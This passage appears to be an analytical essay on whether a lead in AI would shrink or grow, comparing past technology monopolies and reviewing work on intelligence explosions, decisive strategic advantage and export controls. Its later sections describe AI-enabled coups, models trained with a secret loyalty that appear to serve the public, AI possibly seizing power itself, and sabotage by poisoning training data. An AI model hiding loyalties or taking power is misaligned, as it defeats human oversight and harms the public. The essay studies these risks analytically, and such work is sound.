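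Monopolies can last much longer. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom thinks such gaps have shrunk because knowledge now travels faster. This is probably true of products that people can buy and study. It is less true of manufacturing and of hidden methods such as differential cryptanalysis, which outsiders took about 16 years to find. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, but Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's.

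### What made the public wait

The public waited decades when scarcity or the law limited access. Computers were too expensive for individuals until a processor could fit on a chip. NSF's rule kept ordinary business off the internet's main network, and American limits on image resolution helped keep sharp satellite pictures off the market. The web faced neither obstacle and reached the public in eight months.

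A law alone was a weak barrier. Anyone could copy PGP, so it spread abroad more than eight years before the US government allowed such exports. The export rules slowed companies, which had to obey them, much more than they slowed individuals.

A physical bottleneck was a stronger barrier, but only if its owner wanted to keep people out. No civilian could have launched the GPS satellites, yet surveyors were using them within about four years because the Pentagon let them receive the signal. Similarly, hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier AI model, but a company that has one earns money by letting people use it.

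This kind of access is easy to withdraw, whereas nobody could have taken back PGP once it was released. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days in June 2026, and newspapers lost access to satellite pictures of the Gulf for months.

### When secrecy helped

Secrecy preserved a lead when the holder could benefit from the technology without sharing it. Codebreakers don't need customers, and they learn more when their targets suspect nothing, so the CIA could benefit from secretly owning Crypto AG for 48 years. GCHQ gained little by keeping public-key cryptography secret, because it is most useful for secure communication between strangers.

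The bomb also needed no customers, but the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, including some spies. By the usual estimates, spying shortened the American monopoly by only a year or two. The need to find uranium and build reactors protected the monopoly more than secrecy did.

An AI developer can choose whether to sell a model or keep it for its own research. If it sells the model, rivals can distil it. Keeping it means losing the sales, but puts the developer in much the same position as the codebreakers.

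### Who gains influence as a technology matures

Leung's life-cycle model tracks four sources of influence for states, firms and researchers: research money, the ability to innovate, the power to make laws, and public concern. Once products appear, money and innovation shift from the state to firms. But the technology also becomes easier to regulate, because lawmakers can write rules for specific products and companies. Academic researchers lose influence because the work shifts from discovery to products and the state increasingly limits what knowledge they can share.

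The model also includes two conflicts between firms and the state. Firms want to sell to the whole world, while the state wants to keep dangerous technology from its enemies. Firms that sell to the armed forces also risk a public backlash.

In July 2019, when many people thought AI companies were too powerful to regulate, Leung used the model to predict that the American government would gain more control over AI through tools such as export controls. Leung also predicted that some firms would refuse to work with the state on ethical grounds while others would cooperate with little trouble, and that researchers would lose influence, even though employee protests at AI companies seemed to show the opposite.

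The prediction about export controls has held up well. The US government restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In her model, the state's great advantage is that it alone can change the law, but in 2026 officials relied on existing export powers, a voluntary review and requests to individual companies, without waiting for Congress.

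The split between firms is harder to see. In July 2025 Anthropic signed the same kind of Pentagon contract as OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it also raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war and eventually sued the government. One company can evidently belong to both of her groups, depending on what the military wants to do.

The academic researchers in Leung's model have clearly become weaker in frontier AI, since few universities could pay to train a frontier system. Researchers inside companies have done better. Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million to change employers, and a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found led to the export controls on Anthropic. It is less clear whether employees can stop a release they consider unsafe.

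She dates the commercial phase, between the state-funded beginning and the period of heavy regulation, to 1992 to 2000 in aerospace, 1980 to 2000 in biotechnology and 1981 to 1990 in cryptography. She dates the start of AI's commercial phase to 2013. If the export controls of June 2026 ended it, it lasted 13 years, well within the range of the other three. But that range is wide, from 8 to 20 years, so this is only a rough test of timing. She also expected the phase to end typically with a sudden event, such as a notorious failure or misuse, and a jailbreak whose danger security experts disputed is a poor example of one.

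Two of the earlier histories fit the model less well. AT&T launched Telstar in 1962, thirty years before she dates the start of commercial aerospace, and Congress took the international business away from it that summer. In cryptography, the NSA's quarrel with academics came near the beginning, and in 2000 the government gave up most of its export controls because American companies were losing sales over them. American AI companies can now make the same complaint about Chinese competitors, so the controls of 2026 may not last either.

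### Inventing first and profiting most

Britain had the first electronic computer and the first public-key cipher, but American companies earned most of the money from both. Jeffrey Ding's argument that wide adoption matters more than being first would explain this. In an interview with Stanford HAI, he contrasts his argument with the traditional view that a country grows powerful by pioneering a few leading industries, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth.

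His British example is iron. In the late 1700s Britain developed the puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap and plentiful. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports, although on the traditional view Britain should have grown rich by selling iron to the world. The process did not have its main effect on economic growth until about 1815. By then cheap iron had encouraged precise metalworking, and many industries were using iron machinery.

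Between 1870 and 1914, the United States gained the most from machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built very sophisticated tools, but American manufacturers used such tools in far more industries, to make products with standard, interchangeable parts. Ding gives much of the credit to training. A federal law, the Morrill Act, created public universities in every state, and many of them taught engineering. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry.

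These examples support Ding's claims about timing better than his claims about causes. The United States also had a huge home market, which made mass production profitable, and we can't separate the effect of that market from the effect of the supply of engineers with only two examples. Computing has the same problem, because a large market helped IBM at least as much as any skill in spreading the technology.

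Ding estimates that a general-purpose technology may take four decades to affect a nation's productivity. If we count from the deep learning advances of the 2010s, AI would have that effect in the 2050s. On that timescale, it would hardly matter if a Chinese model came out a few months late. China's chip shortage could have a large effect if it lasted, because it limits how many businesses can use AI at once.

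This argument is about economic power over decades, but a military advantage can come much faster. Colossus was useful to Britain as soon as it worked, when no business anywhere had an electronic computer. An AI model that finds flaws in every major operating system could be just as useful to an army on its first day, and a lead of a few months might be enough. Even so, the United States had only two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, when no other country had any, because weapons also have to spread through an army.

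### How much five cases can prove

All five technologies worked and became famous. Governments have also raced to develop technologies that failed. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft between 1946 and 1961 and never flew one on nuclear power. People rarely cite such failures when discussing AI, so a list of well-known cases will make first access look more valuable than it usually is.

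The five cases are also less independent than they look. John von Neumann worked on both the atomic bomb and the early computers, and ENIAC's first job was a hydrogen bomb calculation. GCHQ grew out of Bletchley Park. Sputnik prompted the United States to set up the agency that later built ARPANET. If something unusual about the 1940s and the Cold War caused one of the patterns, it could easily have done so in all five cases. The first holder was American or British each time. Soviet records are also poor enough that some estimates of how far rivals lagged behind are guesses.

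Vermeer acknowledges a similar problem. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. Genetic engineering is a useful addition because its first holders behaved so differently. When scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, they worried about creating microbes that could cause cancer, and researchers around the world voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments. They resumed under agreed restrictions after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

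This restraint depended on a small community that agreed about the danger. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, despite his country's rules and repeated warnings from other scientists. A 2023 call to pause AI development failed at once, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

Researchers have studied the nuclear comparison the most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works and finds that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. It can supply concepts. For example, some authors adapt nuclear deterrence into a proposal that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. It can show mistakes to avoid, such as offering rivals a treaty that would lock in one country's lead, as the Soviets believed the Baruch Plan would. It can also make bold ideas respectable,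 because governments once seriously discussed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear plants.

None of these uses is a prediction. The bomb was developed only once, and nobody can test what would have happened without the spies or the war. Scholars of the same few years also draw different lessons. Grace found that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited success but probably made physicists think harder about the uses of their work. Ord concluded from the Soviet spies that AI developers can't count on keeping a lead long enough to leave safety research until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe worry more that secrecy worsens decisions and destroys trust. The review also left out works that make no recommendations about AI, so it probably misses writers who see nothing to learn from nuclear history.

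Comparing particular features is safer than asking which technology AI resembles overall. Vermeer rates his four cases on the features that matter most for controlling each technology.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risks | Civilian and military uses | Expensive to compete | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
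| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering, 1970s | Yes | No | No | Yes |

He argues that the right comparison for AI depends on how it develops. If AI is dangerous and needs costly equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear controls are a reasonable model. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, strict controls could fail as they did with encryption.

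On these features, AI in 2026 resembles two of the earlier cases. Training a frontier model is like developing nuclear technology, because it takes enormous sums and large numbers of chips that few companies can make. Once a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model, that model is like encryption, because anyone can copy it. Limits on chip sales can affect who trains the next model, but they cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

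## Whether a lead in AI would shrink or grow

With the older technologies, rivals caught up within about seven years. The main reason to think AI will break this pattern is that, unlike an atomic bomb, an AI model can help researchers build a better version. If AI speeds up the leading developer's research, a rival a few months behind might fall further back.

### Why a few months might be enough

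In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom popularised the argument that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each improvement brings the next one sooner, a process known as an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer whose AI does research 100 times as fast as a person. Ten thousand copies of it would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take one year.

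In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a country could gain a lead that large in two or three years. He thinks a few months could be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

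But the coalition won with weapons it had spent decades building, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and run factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Nobody can rule this out, but it would require a lot of manufacturing as well as research.

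*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with the view that AI will automate a lot of work without letting anyone overpower everyone else. It also quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. That could still happen, but in December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind Anthropic's.

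### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Many people doubt that one project could widen its lead over everyone else, because it would seem to have to produce more new ideas than the rest of the world combined. Paul Christiano, for example, expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that forecast but argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

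He began with military history, where the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the entire world of 1910, so a 30-year lead would have been enough for world conquest in the industrial era. If progress became 10 times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and if it became 100 times faster, about four months.

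Kokotajlo argued that a project could get that far ahead by having more secret ideas than any rival. Every project can use published ideas, so the one with the most secrets can stay ahead even if its rivals together discover far more. He also expected spies and leakers to work at roughly their usual speed, because they would still be people, so a secret kept for a year would be worth much more than before.

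The historical step is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo admitted he was no historian. A country also needs enough weapons, not just better ones. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but could not impose its terms on the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo himself later found a different mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects to identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from published research, which pushes both cars like a strong wind, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car needs much less time to cover it.

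He concluded that keeping a three-year lead while everyone sped up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. He still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the important research when the acceleration began.

### Half a year at ten times the speed

Suppose a leader is half a year ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. If the follower speeds up only when it reaches the same point half a year later, the leader will by then have made five years of progress at the old pace. After that both move equally fast, so the follower stays half a year behind, but each half-year now contains what used to be five years of progress. For comparison, GPT-4 came out four years after GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic.

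If a leader and a follower half a year behind both start moving ten times as fast at the same time, the follower still trails by the same amount of progress. But that progress now takes about 18 days instead of half a year.

A follower could also gain some speed by using weaker AI than the leader has. The table shows how the follower's position depends on how fast it can work before it reaches the leader's starting point.

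| Follower's speed until it reaches that point | Lag in calendar time | Lag in old-style progress |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than before | 6 months | 5 years |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 2½ years |
| Five times as fast | About 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Ten times as fast | About 18 days | 6 months |

Current evidence favours a largely shared speed-up, although the measured lags alone can't show this. By Raschka's count, open-weight models were about as far behind in November 2026 as in July 2024. We would expect a steady lag if the speed-up were shared, as in the first row, but also if research had not sped up much at all.

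The leader in AI keeps changing. If AI had sped up only the leader's research, whoever was ahead should have pulled away. Followers can get good AI tools before they build their own. Some of the best models are sold to the public, and anyone can download an open-weight model that is a few months older and use it to write code or plan experiments.

This could change if the leaders stopped selling their best models and used them only for research. A follower would then work with much weaker AI, which would move it towards the top of the table. A follower also needs computers, and Chinese developers have far fewer than American ones, so a Chinese developer with an equally good model might still do less research with it.

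### RAND's model of a lasting lead

A country could also stay ahead because its lead makes it richer. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model of this for RAND, with two economies, a leader and a follower. In the model, the gap in income per person depends on the gaps in AI quality, in how widely AI is used and in the hardware available to run it, as well as on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

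The gaps affect one another. Better AI is useful for more jobs, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. At the same time, the follower copies the leader's technology and learns to use it, which shrinks the gaps.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investors respond quickly. Once the leader's head start is over, two equations describe what happens next, with simpler letters here than Sytsma's:

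- yearly change in the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × usage gap
- yearly change in the usage gap = c × quality gap + d × usage gap

If a and d are negative, each gap would shrink on its own. b and c measure how strongly each gap widens the other. Both gaps close if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c.

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone. The follower catches up if b and c are both 0.1, because their product, 0.01, is smaller than the product of a and d, 0.04. If b and c are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gaps keep widening, even though the follower is copying the leader as fast as before.

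In an intelligence explosion, a is positive because the leader's better AI directly increases its lead in quality. Sytsma always makes d negative, so a × d is negative and the gaps widen whatever b and c are.

Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which at first slows the growth of its lead. But a richer leader can buy hardware faster than the follower can, so the shortage may end up protecting its lead. Slow investment also delays the growth of the lead but doesn't prevent it.

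Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each covering 20 simulated years, choosing the numbers at random and giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the runs. In 2,024 of the 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A longer head start made the gap more extreme but hardly changed how often it closed.

These proportions depend heavily on the range of numbers Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. He drew values of *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which meant that a lead in AI fed itself in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. About 78 per cent of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. To set the upper limit for *a*, he assumed that a quarter of any speed-up in software research would stay with the leader and the rest would spread. The simulation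 can't show whether rivals would share the speed-up, because Sytsma had to assume an answer to run it.

The model is more useful for showing when a follower could still act. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, then tried to restrict the leader's chips and slow its construction of data centres. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Acting earlier helped, but the strongest version still worked in only about a quarter of the explosion cases.

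Sytsma acknowledges the model's limits. He assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it, and he leaves out alliances. Earlier technologies provide no evidence for the values of b and c. The model also keeps these values fixed, but a follower might learn faster when it has more to copy, and then the gap would eventually stop growing. He does not claim that a much richer country could conquer a poorer one; North Korea is very poor, but its nuclear weapons still deter rich countries.

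The model complicates Ding's argument that wide adoption matters more than being first. If using AI widely also makes it better, an early lead and wide adoption may reinforce each other, and the same country could have both.

### What would hold a leader back

Physical work limits how much AI can speed up progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that once AI matches human researchers in total effort, that effort could keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Each year, efficiency would increase tenfold and computing power two and a half times. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Forethought expects AI to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. Mathematics and software would advance fastest, while drug development would still have to wait for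 trials on patients.

Building factories also takes years. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and up to 5.5 years for a data centre. A leader that designed a new weapon in a week would still have to make it in large numbers, which would give rivals time to respond. But the same delays hurt a follower that lacks chips. They therefore make it slower to turn an AI lead into military power, without necessarily helping the follower catch up in AI.

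Imitation helps the follower more directly. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviets needed four years to build a bomb despite their spies, but a thief could use stolen model weights almost at once. Aschenbrenner worries that China could steal the weights of an American automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being less careful. His argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on security that he thought American companies lacked in 2024.

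Rivals could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo doubted that they would share research well, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project that might gain a decisive advantage. But even without doing research together, its members could refuse to sell the leader chips or the machines that make them.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing for a decisive lead in AI. If AI improved armies gradually, other countries could keep up. But if they expected a sudden leap that would make nuclear retaliation impossible, they would have good reason to attack before the leader finished. The paper concludes that governments would be better off if nobody raced, and that each will race only if it expects the others to.

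Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attacks on AI projects could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that feared a rival's AI project would start by spying on it. It could then bribe or blackmail an employee to tamper with the training data, or hack the computers so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

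Sabotage would matter most when the lead is small. A two-month delay would more than erase an 18-day lead, but only a third of a six-month lead. The attacker would also have to know when to act, and the CIA's last forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb was off by years. An AI project may be harder to watch than a reactor, because a company can use the same computers to serve customers one day and run automated research the next. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make such projects easier to watch. If the threat failed, it could start the war it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman warn that a government might attack data centres because it wrongly believed the fighting would stay limited.

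### Who could refuse

A developer with far better AI than its foreign rivals would also be far ahead of everyone else in its own country. In his correction, Kokotajlo wrote that he imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, with help from AI, rather than by fighting it.

In the past, anyone who held a powerful technology needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce, and some of its workers were spies. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal order. If AI systems did the work of all these people, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent.

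Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes two ways this could lead to a coup. A few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves, leaving nobody else with anything comparable. They might also give the AI a secret loyalty, training it to serve them while appearing to work for the public. If the army or the civil service then adopted that AI, it could help the plotters seize power. Aschenbrenner describes a similar danger from an existing dictator, since robot police that always obeyed would never join a rebellion.

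In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter grants that AI systems would at least be following instructions if they took over a country and handed it to the person who had ordered the takeover. But the commenter argues that attempting such a coup would also make it easier for AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, a coup would be riskier for a sensible plotter, but that does little to reassure everyone else.

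Developers could also train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. That would protect against customers and perhaps officials, but less well against the people who do the training. Outsiders might never find out about such an attempt. The public learned about Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest internal models because people talked to a reporter, and an AI workforce probably wouldn't talk to reporters unless someone had designed it to.

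For now, a coup of this kind would need people, because no army has replaced its soldiers with robots and a model cannot occupy a parliament building by breaking into computers. The danger would grow gradually as governments gave AI more of the jobs in which people can now refuse orders.

### One project or several

Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, in a single project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that such a project could become a world government without anyone planning it, if it started a large enough intelligence explosion. The paper also raises the possibility that competitors would soon catch up.

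The main attraction of a single project is that Western companies would no longer have to race each other. Pooling their computers might also increase the American lead over China, leaving more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment, while a two-month lead would not. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which mostly warns against a single project, concedes that it may be harder to agree on high safety standards when many groups are building AI.

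But China would probably respond by speeding up its own work, so the lead might not grow. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a giant government compound in the desert would be easy to see from space and to attack. A single project could also become slow and bureaucratic, and competition has some safety benefits, because companies have a reason to expose each other's mistakes.

Security is just as hard to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but foreign spies would try much harder to get in. Forethought concludes that it might keep out terrorists and small countries but do little to stop China.

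A single project would concentrate power. If one project had replaced all the AI companies before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, only the people running it could have refused the Pentagon, and no outside company would have had models good enough to check the project's. The government could promise to let other companies sell the project's AI and to accept outside oversight, but it could later break those promises without losing customers to a competitor.

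For this reason Forethought tentatively judges that a single project would do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is uncertain. The arithmetic of leads supports that judgement. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models, which others can use to speed up their own research. A government project could keep its best AI secret for years, which would put its followers near the top of the table.

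An international project might reduce the rivalry between countries, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses how one could work. As with the Baruch Plan, the countries involved would have to agree on which of them takes the first risk.

But several companies limit one another only while they have similar abilities and different owners, and while the government can't quietly direct them all. And if each kept its strongest models for its own staff, the public would depend on a handful of small groups instead of one.
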